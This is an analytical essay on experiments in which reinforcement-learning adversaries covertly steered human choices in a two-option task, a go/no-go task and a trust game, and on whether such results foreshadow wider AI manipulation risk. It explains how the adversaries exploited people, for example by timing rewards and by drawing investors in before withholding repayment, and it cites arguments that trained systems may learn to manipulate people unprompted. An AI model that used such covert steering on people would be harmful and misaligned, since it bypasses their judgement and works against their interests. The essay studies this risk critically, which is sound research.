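# What adversarial steering of human learners implies for AI manipulation risk

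## How an algorithm was trained to steer people's choices, and what it achieved

In adversarial steering of human learners, an algorithm shifts people's choices by controlling the rewards or events they encounter. This has worked in a handful of laboratory tasks. The results could be an early warning that AI systems will exploit human learning on a dangerous scale, or the tasks could be too simple to show much about influence outside the laboratory.

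Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) reported the main experiments in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. Two of them worked at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and the third at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics. They started from the discovery that changing a picture too slightly for people to notice can make a neural network misclassify it. They wanted to know whether human choice has similar weak points, and whether a machine could find them without a psychologist's help.

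Steering means changing what a person chooses by controlling the feedback or events they encounter, whether or not the change does any harm. Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, give an everyday example. The organiser of a weekly seminar knows in advance which guest lecturers are interesting and spreads them over the year to keep attendance up. The organiser changes only the order of the lectures and gives the students no argument for coming.

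Rational persuasion offers reasons that the other person can examine, as when a friend sets out the running costs of two cars. An open incentive, such as a discount advertised in a shop window, openly changes the rewards of a choice. Manipulation is influence that is covert or that bypasses a person's judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) includes the example of a man who fails to convince a woman with reasons and then tries to make her feel guilty for preferring her own plan.

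Recent work on AI distinguishes manipulation from other influence in much the same way. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as often covert and contrasts it with reasons that a person can consciously evaluate. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) classes it as a harmful subset of persuasion that works by subverting a person's reasoning. Steering can be manipulative or not. A seminar organiser who explains her timetable is not manipulating anyone, but an algorithm that secretly arranges rewards until a player favours the left-hand square comes much closer to manipulation, because the player cannot weigh an influence they do not know about.

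### Learning from rewards, and networks with a memory

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a program by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a number that scores the outcome, and adjusts itself so that the scores add up to more over the long run. Psychologists have used the same idea as a model of people. In Q-learning, the best-known version, the learner keeps an estimate Q of what each option is worth and corrects it after every outcome:

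Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a))

Here a is the option the learner chose, r is 1 if the learner received a reward and 0 otherwise, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how far a single outcome moves the estimate. With α at 0.2, a reward raises an estimate of 0.40 to 0.52. The learner then chooses the option with the higher estimate more often.

In *Models that learn how humans learn*, Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) had 101 people, some healthy and some with depression or bipolar disorder, press one of two buttons to win chocolates or crackers. The healthy participants were less likely to repeat a choice just after it earned a reward. No setting of the standard Q-learning model can produce that pattern, because in the model a reward always makes the same choice more attractive.

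The 2019 team therefore used a recurrent neural network, which starts with very few assumptions about how people learn. On each trial, the network takes in the person's last choice and the reward that followed, combines them with its internal state, a set of stored numbers that carries information from earlier trials, and outputs a probability for each possible next choice. Fitting the network means adjusting its connection weights until those probabilities match people's actual next choices as closely as possible. The fitted network predicted the choices of people whose data were not used to fit it better than Q-learning and the other simple models the team tried.

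### Building the adversary

A network of this type served in the 2020 experiments as the learner model, a stand-in for people. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted it to records of ordinary human play, meaning play that no algorithm was trying to influence. The fitting minimised

L(Θ) = −Σₙ Σₜ log πₙₜ(aₙₜ)

where Θ stands for the network's weights and πₙₜ(aₙₜ) is the probability that the network gave to the choice that person n actually made on trial t. A choice to which the network had given 80% adds about 0.22 to the sum, and a choice to which it had given 10% adds about 2.30, so confident mistakes cost the most. Once the fit was good the researchers froze the weights, and the learner model changed no further.

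These networks were very small. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan report in their *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* that the internal state consisted of ten numbers for the two-option task, eight for the go/no-go task and three for the trust game. An adversary drives people into sequences of rewards that ordinary play seldom produces, and a model fitted to ordinary play may predict badly there. The team chose small networks partly because they hoped these would be less affected by this problem, known as covariate shift.

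The next step was to train the adversary, the algorithm that sets the rewards or events to move the person toward its own target, which may be harmful or benign. In the two-option task, the adversary was a second neural network. Before each trial, it received the learner model's internal state and predicted probabilities, the trial number, and the number of rewards already assigned to each option. It then assigned a reward to both options, only the first, only the second, or neither. It earned a point whenever the learner model picked the target option, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to maximize its total points over a session. This method suited the problem because a reward that reduced the adversary's influence at first could still raise the total by helping later.

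Dezfouli and colleagues trained 18 configurations of this adversary for up to 900,000 iterations each. They ran 2,000 simulated sessions at each checkpoint and kept the version with the highest average bias, which is the percentage of trials on which the learner chooses the target option. A bias of 50% means no steering.

Training the adversary directly on people would have been impractical because people respond too slowly and the training needs too many samples. If every iteration had required one human choice, the longest run of a single configuration would have taken 9,000 sessions of 100 trials. Researchers can also fit a stand-in model to existing records and train several adversaries with different goals against it. But the whole approach then depends on how accurately the model predicts people's choices when an adversary is trying to steer them.

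In the last step, the adversary interacted with new people. The learner model now tracked each person's actual choices and rewards instead of making choices itself. Its internal state gave the adversary a running summary of the person's history, which the adversary used to set the next reward. Neither network was still being trained, so the adversary relied on what it had learned in simulation. An adversary that reacts to the person's choices in this way is called closed-loop, while an open-loop adversary does not see them.

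### The two-option task

Dan and Loewenstein had designed the first task for a public competition in which researchers would submit schedules of rewards for biasing people's choices. The player makes 100 choices between a square on the left of the screen and one on the right. After each choice, a smiling face means a reward and a sad face means none. The rewards are in place before the player chooses, and the player does not find out whether the other square had a reward.

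Steering people's choices would be trivial if the adversary could reward the target every time and the other square never. Dan and Loewenstein therefore imposed a reward budget that required exactly 25 rewards for the target and exactly 25 for the other square over the 100 trials. The adversary decides only when the rewards fall, which still leaves about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible schedules even if it fixes every reward in advance. In the 2020 experiment, the software gave an option no more rewards once it had received 25. If an option was falling behind, the software gave it a reward on every remaining trial until it reached 25.

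Dezfouli and colleagues first tested the procedure on artificial players. They generated data from 1,000 Q-learners, fitted a learner model to the data, and trained an adversary against that model, without giving either network the information that the players used Q-learning. The adversary got the Q-learners to choose the target on 73.4% of trials.

For the experiment with people, they fitted the learner model to data that Dan and Loewenstein had published on 484 participants. Those participants had played under reward schedules set in advance, with the same budget, so the model had at least been fitted to uneven sequences of rewards. The team then recruited 157 new participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. On average, they chose the target on 70% of trials, somewhat less often than the learner model had in simulation. A shift of that size is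 very unlikely to be due to chance (P < 0.001), but the team measured it against 50%, the share one would naively expect from equal budgets, rather than against a second group of people who played a random schedule.

The 70% figure is the average share of trials in which participants picked the target square. A typical participant picked it about 70 times and the other square about 30 times, whereas choosing both equally would have given 50 and 50. Donnellan (2021) wrote in *AI can now learn to manipulate human behaviour*, a summary for the general public, that the AI "was successful about 70% of the time", which could easily be misread as success with seven people in ten.

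*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) later reported 69.8% on the same task and budget with a hand-written algorithm. This makes a shift of roughly 20 points more credible, because it does not depend on one team's network or one sample of people.

Dezfouli and colleagues ran the adversary against the learner model to see how it used rewards to steer choices. It usually began with an unbroken run of rewards on the target. Once the simulated player had settled on the target, the adversary gave rewards there less often, which saved part of the budget for later and hardly changed the player's choices. If the player switched to the other square, the adversary rewarded the target more often for a few trials until the player came back.

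The adversary also had to assign 25 rewards to the non-target square, and each one that a player found was a reason to choose that square again. It therefore assigned them when the player was unlikely to choose that square. If the learner model gives the target an 80% chance of being chosen, a reward on the other square has an 80% chance of going unseen, and it still counts toward the 25. The team calls this "burning" the rewards.

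One of the simulated players tended to alternate between squares. After it tried the non-target square and found nothing, it was likely to return to the target on the next trial. The adversary placed a reward on the non-target square for that trial, when the player was likely to miss it.

A person without a model might have thought of part of this strategy. Dan and Loewenstein had already described a schedule that puts all the target's rewards at the beginning and all the others at the end, on the principle that first impressions last. The trained adversary also reacts to the individual player. Its tactics were fitted to the kind of player it had trained on, since an adversary trained on human data had little effect on simulated Q-learners, and vice versa. However, this account of the tactics is the researchers' interpretation of a few simulated sessions. They did not test which tactics mattered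 by removing them one at a time with human players.

### The go/no-go task

In the second experiment, the adversary controlled the order of events instead of handing out rewards. Each participant watched shapes appear on a screen over 350 trials. On 90% of trials the shape was a "go" signal, such as an orange circle, and the participant had to press the space bar as fast as possible. On the other 10% it was a "no-go" signal, such as a blue triangle, and the participant had to hold back. Frequent go signals build a habit of pressing, and the task measures how well people can stop themselves. Pressing on a no-go trial and failing to press on a go trial both counted as errors.

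The adversary's goal was to cause as many errors as possible. The proportions of go and no-go signals were fixed, so it had 35 no-go signals to place. It was open-loop, meaning it received no information about the participant, only the trial number and how many signals of each kind had already appeared. Because the trials came too quickly for a distant server to keep up, Dezfouli and colleagues ran the adversary in the participant's web browser.

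The learner model was fitted to data from 770 people who had seen the signals in random order, and the adversary was tested on 139 others. People made an average of 9.5 errors when the order was random and 11.7 when the adversary chose it, a statistically significant increase of 23% (P < 0.001). The share of trials with an error rose from about 2.7% to about 3.3%.

Both averages include only participants who made fewer than 32 errors. The researchers took this cut-off from the 75th percentile of performance and also applied it to participants who faced the adversary. Such a rule helps exclude people on an online marketplace who click through without paying attention, but it also selects participants on the quantity that the experiment measures. The result therefore holds for fairly careful participants. Anyone whom the adversary pushed to 32 errors or more would have been excluded from the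 average, which may have made the effect look smaller than it was.

People in the random-order group made more mistakes on no-go signals as the session went on, and the adversary shifted the no-go signals toward the end without putting them all there. A dense cluster would probably have made people more alert, since they would have had to concentrate only for one short stretch. The trained schedule was a compromise between this effect and the rise in mistakes late in the session.

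Dezfouli and colleagues concede that the number of extra errors "may seem modest" but reply that any significant change is an achievement in such a stripped-down task. Both points seem right. The open-loop adversary could only reorder 35 signals, yet it had a reliable effect of about two extra errors in 350 trials. People on both sides of the dispute call the effects in these experiments as a whole "small". That description fits this result, but it fits much less well the task in which people came to choose one of two equally endowed squares more than twice as often as the other.

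The two tasks remain in use. George, Iyer and colleagues used both in *Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, to look for traces of adversarial rewards in records of behaviour.

### The trust game

The third experiment used a ten-round money game between an investor and a trustee. In each round, the investor receives 20 units and can pass any part of them to the trustee. The experimenter triples the amount passed, and the trustee decides how much of the tripled sum to send back. Both players do well if the investor passes on a lot and the trustee repays fairly, but the trustee doesn't have to repay anything.

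People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee, which could repay 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. To fit the learner model, Dezfouli and colleagues first had 232 people play against a trustee whose repayments were random. They tended to invest more after a generous repayment. To earn a lot, a trustee therefore has to balance keeping the current proceeds against repaying enough to encourage future investments.

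The team trained two adversaries, one to earn as much as possible and the other to make earnings equal. The first adversary's score in each round was the tripled investment minus the repayment. The second scored nothing until the last round, when it received a penalty equal to the difference between the two players' totals. Of the new participants, 209 played against the first adversary and 155 against the second.

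The adversary that played for its own earnings earned significantly more than the random trustee or the adversary that played for equality, and the latter left a significantly smaller gap between the players than either of the others. The article does not print the totals in its text, but a journalist's account, proto.life's *Artificial Intelligence Is Learning to Manipulate You* (2021), gives approximate ones. The trustee earned about 190 of the players' joint 450 units when it repaid at random, 270 of 415 when it played for its own earnings, and 230 of 470 when it played for equality. The amounts invested can be calculated from the joint totals, since each unit the investor passes on adds two units to a joint total that would be 200 if nobody invested anything.

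| Trustee | Trustee's total | Investor's total | Units invested, out of 200 | Share of the tripled money that the trustee kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random repayments | 190 | 260 | 125 | 51% |
| Trained to earn the most | 270 | 145 | about 108 | 84% |
| Trained to equalise earnings | 230 | 240 | 135 | 57% |

Investors who faced the adversary trained to earn the most finished with about 145 units on average. They would have finished with 200 if they had kept every unit.

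The adversary's strategy fits that outcome. It began with high repayments, up to 75% when the investor had offered very little, then cut them sharply once investments had grown, and repaid nothing in the last round. The equalising adversary also repaid generously in the early rounds, but it did so because equal totals require larger investments. An investor who passes on fewer than five units ends the round ahead whatever the trustee does. Later, its repayments followed the size of the investment. When the investor passed on 10 units, the equalising adversary returned around 30% of the tripled sum, which left each player with roughly 20 units.

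The trust game is harder to interpret as evidence of steering than the other two experiments. A trustee can raise its earnings by influencing the investor or simply by keeping more, and the table suggests that most of the gain came from keeping more, since people invested somewhat less with the earn-the-most adversary than with the random one. The adversary may still have kept people investing more than half of their money while it returned about a sixth of the tripled sum. Showing that the timing of its repayments was responsible would require a comparison with a trustee that returned the same small share in every round, which Dezfouli and colleagues do not report. The game also has no reward budget, and the early repayments were real money that the investor could see. On their own, those payments resemble an open incentive, though the plan to stop them was covert.

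### Stakes and unmeasured effects

The payments were small, starting with a flat 40 cents for every participant. In the two-option task, each smiling face added one cent, so a player who collected all 50 rewards would have gained only 50 cents more. In the trust game, each unit was worth one cent, so participants facing the adversary trained to earn the most lost an average of about 55 cents compared with investing nothing. Dezfouli and colleagues mention no bonus for accuracy in the go/no-go task. People with only a few cents at stake have little reason to ask why the left-hand square keeps winning. They might look harder if the sum were a month's rent, but the experiments cannot show whether they would, because the stakes never varied.

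The researchers also did not report any measure of whether participants suspected that something was arranging the rewards, which matters for the question of manipulation. Angeliki Lazaridou, a DeepMind researcher who had no part in the work, told proto.life that awareness might not help in the go/no-go task because the signals come too fast: "No matter how conscious I am, I still can't do better, right?" Her guess is plausible for that one task, but the researchers did not test it by warning half of the participants.

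The published results also cover only people's behaviour within each short task, while the adversary was running. They include no test of whether people who had come to favour one square still did so in a later session without the adversary, or whether people exploited by the trustee became warier of their next partner.

CSIRO published two very different descriptions of the same results. In a February 2021 press release, Dezfouli called the research "theoretical" but its implications "potentially quite staggering" (CSIRO, 2021). Six days later, Donnellan wrote on the agency's blog that the findings were still "quite abstract" and "involved limited and unrealistic situations".

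## The case that small laboratory effects warn of larger ones

People who treat these experiments as an early warning do not claim that a choice between two squares matters in itself. They argue that the same method could do much more with fewer restrictions. Different writers have stated different parts of the argument, which has five steps:

1. The adversary found its tactics without any theory of human bias.
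2. It had a single means of influence and a strict budget, and people's choices still moved.
3. The method needs only records of behaviour and control over feedback, and online platforms have both.
4. Deployed systems also have more means of influence, longer contact with people and data about each individual.
5. Steering should therefore become stronger as the laboratory's limits fall away.

Steps 1 and 2 describe experimental results. Steps 3 and 4 combine facts about platforms with the assumption that the method would work there. Step 5 is a prediction, and the argument depends on it most, because without it the experiments show only that an algorithm can steer people in very simple tasks.

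### Finding weaknesses automatically

The adversary learned patterns from the learner model, such as the lasting effect of first impressions and the rise in mistakes late in a session, without Dezfouli and colleagues programming them in. The learner model was a type of network that they had favoured in 2019 because it needed no manual engineering. In the 2020 article, they suggest that the habits of choice it captured and the adversary exploited can be seen as implicit generalisations of cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists have catalogued. They leave the link between the adversary's strategies and the known biases to later research.

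An automatic search doesn't need a psychologist to supply it with human weaknesses, and it might find some that nobody has named, so guarding against known biases may not be enough. Its owner could also rerun it for each new task. The adversary's tactics seem to have come from the data on people. The adversary trained on human data got simulated Q-learners to choose the target on only 55.2% of trials, and the one trained on Q-learners reached only 58.1% against the learner model of people.

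The researchers still chose the task, the target and the scoring. A rule that Shani-Narkiss and colleagues wrote by hand, based on a hunch that regular patterns attract people, also did about as well as the automated methods. So automation has not yet steered people further than human insight has in this task, though it needs less of that insight.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) makes a similar claim about conversational AI. It reports a randomised trial with 233 participants, in which agents with a simple manipulative objective could sway people as effectively as agents that used established psychological strategies. The article concludes that such manipulation could become widespread because it takes no expertise. However, a chatbot given no instructions in psychology may still know manipulative strategies, because models trained on human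 writing may pick them up and reproduce them unprompted (*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, 2026). The 2020 adversary had no such material to draw on, so it is a clearer example of a machine finding human weaknesses by itself.

The claim about restrictions rests on how Dezfouli and colleagues defended their modest go/no-go result. They argued that any significant change is an achievement in an "extremely austere" task. The same defence applies to the two-option task, which had a strict budget, but much less well to the trust game, because it had none.

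### From the laboratory to the platform

Dezfouli and colleagues note that their method can run wherever enough records of ordinary behaviour exist, and they claim that in principle it applies to any decision task and any goal. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) supports the first point with a different technique. Its agents learned entirely from recordings of people interacting with one another, none of which showed successful influence. By combining pieces of what people had done, the agents still learned to steer human partners toward better performance, even on new tasks. An operator would therefore not need records of past manipulation to learn how to influence people.

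George and colleagues open their 2026 abstract by linking their work to everyday technology, saying that billions of people interact daily with systems that control the delivery of rewards. This is their motivation, not a finding. Their evidence comes from the two-option and go/no-go tasks, and they omit the billions of users from a second abstract for the same paper.

The economist Georgios Petropoulos gave a fuller account of what platforms control in *The dark side of artificial intelligence* (2022), a post for the Brussels think tank Bruegel. Digital firms, he writes, can choose how to present an offer and when to make it, and can aim it at one person. He describes an economic model in which a platform detects "prime vulnerability moments" and advertises products that users then buy on impulse, even if the products are bad. The platform gains and the user loses. This resembles the adversary's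 control of timing, but the model assumes that the platform can recognise the right moment, which an experiment would have to show.

Platforms clearly have records and control over feedback, but it is less clear whether their records are good enough. The two-option task recorded every reward a player received, whereas a shop or a social network records only part of what influences its customers. A learner model fitted to such records might attribute the effect of a friend's advice to an advertisement.

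Personal data could strengthen an AI system's influence. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a system that has learned someone's values, biases and emotional vulnerabilities could choose the arguments and framings most likely to work on that person. Over a long period, it adds, such a system could shift what the person wants while appearing only to serve them, which it calls "preference laundering". The 100-trial experiment could not have produced this effect, because participants had no long relationship with the machine and were steered only toward an arbitrary square.

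Some laboratory evidence suggests that data on individuals would help an adversary. George and colleagues report that patterns in a person's baseline behaviour predicted how susceptible that person was to steering, with a correlation of −0.60. Taken at face value, the correlation means that baseline behaviour accounts for about a third of the variation in susceptibility between people. An adversary could use this to choose whom to target, but not to work out how much further it could push them.

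### Why the effects are supposed to grow

Jun Shern, who admired the study, wrote in his reading notes that he had a sense that the reinforcement learning of 2021 "should be able to take this much further", with more people, less obvious rewards, and images, video, text or voice in place of squares. He was hoping for machines that coach people and settle conflicts.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues give a more specific reason to expect larger effects. They suggest treating their result as "a lower bound" on what their algorithm could do, because they made several design decisions arbitrarily. Other patterns might attract people more, and a better schedule would leave fewer of the target's rewards unused until the last trials. But they also say the algorithm may work less well in real settings, so the result is at most a lower bound for the same task. Even that is uncertain, because a trained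 network and a hand-written rule both ended up near 70%, which doesn't prove there is a ceiling but gives little reason to expect much higher figures.

The prediction does have a sound mathematical core. Let Π be the set of strategies that the laboratory rules allow, Π′ the larger set that remains when someone relaxes the rules, and B(π) the average bias that a strategy π produces. Since Π′ contains every strategy in Π,

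max{B(π) : π in Π′} ≥ max{B(π) : π in Π}

The inequality holds because an adversary can always ignore extra options, so having them cannot make its best result worse. But it also holds if the best result stays the same, so it gives no reason to expect a large increase. It compares two sets of strategies against the same people in the same situation. Moving from a laboratory task to a purchase or an election changes B, because people have more at stake, more time to think and other sources of advice. The inequality also concerns the best possible strategy, which the adversary still has to find. The further the adversary moves from the behaviour in its records, the less reliable its learner model becomes.

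Whether steering grows as the limits fall therefore has to be measured. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review by an international group of experts, says that many factors could make AI more manipulative but that there is "limited evidence on how large these effects will be". It cites one estimate that persuasiveness rises by about 1.8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training compute. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would add about 5.4 points. It describes mixed results for personalisation, with gains of around three points in some studies and little or nothing in others. These figures concern persuasion by language models, not control of rewards, but they do not support the idea that each additional advantage produces a dramatic jump.

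### A strong version and a weak one

The strong version of the argument concludes that large and dangerous effects are likely. For that to be true, the power to steer people must grow, and someone, or some training process, must aim it at targets that harm them. In 2021, Create, an Australian engineering magazine, quoted an expert named Liu as saying that AI could not manipulate people unless an engineer developed the algorithm behind it. That was true of the adversaries in the 2020 experiments, whose targets the researchers had picked.

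*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) argues that a system that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to do so, because its rewards usually depend in some way on what people do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, may reward manipulation that no designer asked for. This makes it more plausible that a system would steer people toward harmful targets, even if its engineers never intended it to, but how far people would move toward those targets remains an open question.

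The weak version of the argument is that a machine in these experiments learned to steer people by controlling feedback, so it is reasonable to watch for systems that do the same. This argument requires only that the effects have a real possibility of growing and that monitoring is a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent. Dezfouli took this position when he told proto.life that "now that we know what's possible, we can guard against nefarious behavior".

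Shani-Narkiss and colleagues add a reason for vigilance that does not depend on better AI. They cite a meta-analysis of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented. After correcting for the tendency to publish only successful studies, it found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which is almost nothing. They worry that malicious actors could exploit the belief that such influence is harmless, and they warn regulators that subtle changes to a decision environment can do real damage. Their experiment supports the warning that some hidden influences work much better than the average nudge, but it does not show how common those influences are.

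The weak version is well supported. The strong version may turn out to be right, but the experiments supply only its starting point.

### How the study reached the public

Much of the public discussion began with CSIRO's own publicity. Its press release (CSIRO, 2021) used the study to call for proper governance of AI. Hurt's article for Discover magazine, *AI Is Learning to Manipulate Us, and We Don't Know Exactly How*, quotes Dezfouli from the release on the "staggering" implications but leaves out his admission that the research was theoretical. It then moves from the experiments to Facebook, advertising and elections.

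Jon Whittle, the director of CSIRO's digital research arm, gave a more cautious account in *AI can now learn to influence human behaviour*, published on Data61's website (Whittle, 2021). He concluded that machines can learn to steer human choices, but that there was no need to worry about a machine takeover "just yet". The Conversation ran the article with "manipulate" instead of "influence" in the headline. Asia Times and The Next Web also ran it, and it appeared on the CSIRO blog under Donnellan's name.

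The article wrongly says that in each experiment the machine "learned from participants' responses", and Bruegel repeats the error almost word for word. The learning had finished before the test participants arrived, and the go/no-go adversary received no information about them. Readers of these accounts could easily imagine a machine that learns about each person and improves as it goes, which would be much closer to the personalised systems in step 4 than anything the researchers built.

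proto.life began its article with a superintelligent machine talking its way out of confinement and ended with a robot selling used cars. It paired the study with Adversarial Taboo, a word game in which an attacker tries to make its opponent say a secret word. A program that merely repeated comments from Reddit beat human opponents in 46% of games and lost 10%, with the rest tied. This suggests that people can be easy to lead in conversation too. But they lost nothing by saying the word except the game, and the program did not learn how to lead them.

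Legal writers have used the study as part of a larger case. Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, cites it in her first footnote as an example of new ways to exploit weaknesses in human decisions, then discusses the millions of people who use systems that learn their habits. She argues that the draft of the EU's AI Act had the wrong targets. It proposed to ban subliminal techniques and the exploitation of groups made vulnerable by age or disability, but a learning system can find weaknesses in anyone. The experiments fit that criticism, since their participants did not belong to a specially vulnerable group and could see every stimulus. Cohen's claim that the threat is "imminent" goes beyond what the experiments show.

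### The same method for benign ends

Dezfouli and colleagues point out that the same framework can serve cooperative ends, and they trained the equalising trustee to demonstrate this. Others have used related methods to help people. Harvard's engineering school describes a study with more than 1,000 participants in which reinforcement learning adapted an AI's recommendations to individual users and helped them make more accurate decisions.

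These uses are consistent with the prediction that steering will grow stronger. If more data and more means of influence strengthen steering, they should do so whether the goal is to help people or harm them. But success in helping people is weak evidence about the power to harm them, because someone who wants to make an accurate decision has no reason to resist a machine that helps, while someone who is losing money may notice and stop.

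The cooperative results matter more for deciding how to respond to the risk. A ban on learning to influence people would also rule out the coach and the decision aid, yet covert influence can fail to respect a person's judgement even when its goal is good. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* gives the example of an AI agent that prompts someone to stand up. The prompt may serve the person's interests if their vital signs suggest a health risk, but it may be exploitative if the agent sends it mainly to satisfy an insurer's rules on behaviour. An inspector who saw only the message could not tell these cases apart.

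## The case that laboratory tasks say little about persuasion in the world

A sceptic can accept all the results of these experiments and still doubt that they have much to do with persuasion. Persuasion usually means changing a belief or preference that someone already holds. A player in the two-option task has no opinion of the left-hand square before the first click and no reason to care about it afterwards, so their choices may be very easy to influence.

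Giving in to the steering also cost players almost nothing. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues found that, among people who faced the hand-written algorithm, those who divided their choices fairly evenly won 28 rewards on average, while everyone else won 24.6. At one cent per reward, a lopsided preference cost about three cents over a hundred choices. A player could have noticed the loss and reasonably decided to ignore it.

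The adversary was also the players' only source of information. Someone buying a phone can read reviews, ask a friend, look up the seller or put off the decision, whereas a player in the two-option task can only pick an option and see the result. Investors in the trust game could opt out by keeping all 20 units in every round. They still invested about half their money with a trustee that kept most of the proceeds, which counts somewhat against the sceptics. But they could not take the money to another trustee or find out how this one had treated earlier partners.

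A simple calculation shows why existing beliefs matter. Suppose a person has seen an option pay out s times in n tries. If they began with no idea of its chance of paying out and believe that the chance is fixed, probability theory recommends the estimate

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The adversary in the two-option task always starts with a newcomer who has seen no tries, while a political campaign or an established brand mostly deals with people who have years of experience behind their opinions. Experience makes an estimate harder to change. A newcomer estimates the chance of a reward at 0.50, and a single reward raises that to 0.67. Someone who has seen 49 rewards in 98 tries also estimates it at 0.50, but one more reward raises that only to 0.505. Experience protects people less if they suspect that things have changed, as voters may after a scandal.

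### What laboratory games reveal about behaviour elsewhere

Economists have long argued over the external validity of their experiments, meaning how far a result from one setting holds in others. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, argued that behaviour in the laboratory depends on at least five things besides money: moral considerations, scrutiny by others, the context of the decision, who chooses to take part, and the size of the stakes.

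One of their examples is List's work with sports-card dealers. In the laboratory, dealers who received higher offers gave better cards in return, though the rules did not require it. List then sent buyers to dealers at a card show, where the dealers did not know anyone was recording their behaviour. These dealers gave hardly any extra quality for a higher price unless the buyer could have the card checked and might come back.

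The card show example applies most directly to the trust game. Reputation kept the dealers honest, and a trustee that kept 84% of the proceeds would soon get a bad reputation if its partners could talk to one another. The argument applies less well to the two-option task. Levitt and List expected their criticism to matter most for games with a strong moral component, which a choice between two squares lacks.

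The evidence on whether higher stakes change behaviour is also mixed. Levitt and List describe an experiment in which people divided a sum of money with someone else. When the sum rose from $10 to $100, the median offer fell from 40% to 20%. Another experiment found no perceptible difference between $10 and $40. Larger sums can therefore change behaviour, but we can't assume they would stop an adversary from steering people's choices.

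In a 2011 defence of laboratory experiments, the behavioural economist Colin Camerer argued that most experiments test general theories rather than forecast behaviour in a particular place. He added that experimenters can vary most of the features Levitt and List object to, and that laboratory and field results tend to agree when researchers match the two settings closely. Levitt and List had already conceded in a footnote that generalisability may not matter when the aim is to test a general theory.

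Camerer's defence applies better to the steering experiments themselves than to the conclusions people draw from them. The two-option task is a fair test of whether an automated search can find and use regularities in human choice, but it is a weaker basis for predictions about advertising or elections because it does not closely match either. In *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, which includes a response to Camerer, Al-Ubaydli and List concluded that strong empirical claims must wait for more field experiments that connect the laboratory to the settings of interest.

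List has since argued, in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (List, 2026), that laboratory and field experiments measure different quantities, so neither can replace the other. For example, a laboratory game might show that people give much more when giving becomes cheaper, without revealing what a tax break on charitable gifts would do. He places the natural field experiment, in which people go about their ordinary business without knowing that they are in a study, at the opposite end from the laboratory. A natural field experiment on steering could use an app that changed only the timing of its rewards. List notes that large technology firms already run thousands of field experiments on their customers, so some of them could measure such an effect, though they might not publish it.

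List also describes an experiment by Huber and colleagues (2023), who randomly assigned thousands of people to different experimental designs testing whether competition affects moral behaviour. The variation between designs was about 1.6 times the average sampling error, so the usual margin of error around a single experiment leaves out much of the uncertainty. The two teams that steered people to about 70% used the same budget, payments and number of trials, so a different design could still change the effect substantially.

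### Whether people learn the same way in different tasks

Levitt and List cite a finding from 1928 that the people who cheat in one situation are not the people who cheat in another. Something similar may hold for learning. In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) gave 291 people aged 8 to 30 three learning tasks in one session. In the first, participants learned which of two flowers each butterfly preferred. In the second, they looked for a gold coin in one of two boxes, and the correct box changed without warning. In the third, they learned which of three buttons went with each picture. The feedback in this task was always accurate, and the number of pictures to remember varied.

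The team fitted a learning model to each task and compared the same people's parameters across tasks. The learning rate for good outcomes, the α of the Q-learning formula, averaged 0.22 with the butterflies, 0.77 with the boxes and 0.07 with the buttons. If a participant's estimate of an option is 0.40, a reward raises it to about 0.44 at the lowest rate and 0.86 at the highest. The differences made sense, since people need to revise their estimates quickly when the correct box keeps changing. Every parameter the team compared varied more between tasks than between people doing the same task.

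Differences between people partly carried over from task to task. People who learned quickly from rewards in the butterfly task tended to do so in each of the other tasks, and people who made noisy choices in it tended to make them in the others too. But the box and button tasks did not predict each other, even though both involved learning from rewards. Forgetting and the learning rate for bad outcomes did not carry over. To check whether their method could have missed stable traits, Eckstein and colleagues simulated players who kept the same parameters in every task, and the method detected that stability.

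These results weaken the argument that personal data will make steering much stronger. A profile built from someone's behaviour in a game may reveal little about how that person responds to a news feed, which differs from the game far more than the three tasks differed from one another. The results are less of an obstacle to an adversary that works in a single setting. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted a new learner model for each task, and a platform could likewise use records from the setting in which it wanted to steer people.

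### Nudges outside the laboratory

Nudges give some idea of how well small changes to a choice work in ordinary life. In a meta-analysis, Maier and colleagues (2022) estimated their average effect at 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for publication bias. According to Shani-Narkiss and colleagues, the 95% credible interval, which probably contains the true average, ran from 0.00 to 0.14. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' own algorithm had an effect of 1.16 standard deviations, almost thirty times the nudge average.

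That ratio exaggerates the contrast. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues averaged each person's behaviour over a hundred choices, which smooths out much of the randomness in single choices and inflates the standardised effect. Many nudge trials observe only one decision per person, such as whether someone enrols in a programme. Even so, the gap is large enough to support the sceptics' suspicion that people are much easier to influence when they have no stake in the choice.

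Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) compared nudge trials published in academic journals with 126 trials run by two American nudge units, teams that test nudges for government agencies. The average nudge raised the share of people who took the desired action by 8.7 percentage points in the academic trials and by 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials, which covered about 23 million people.

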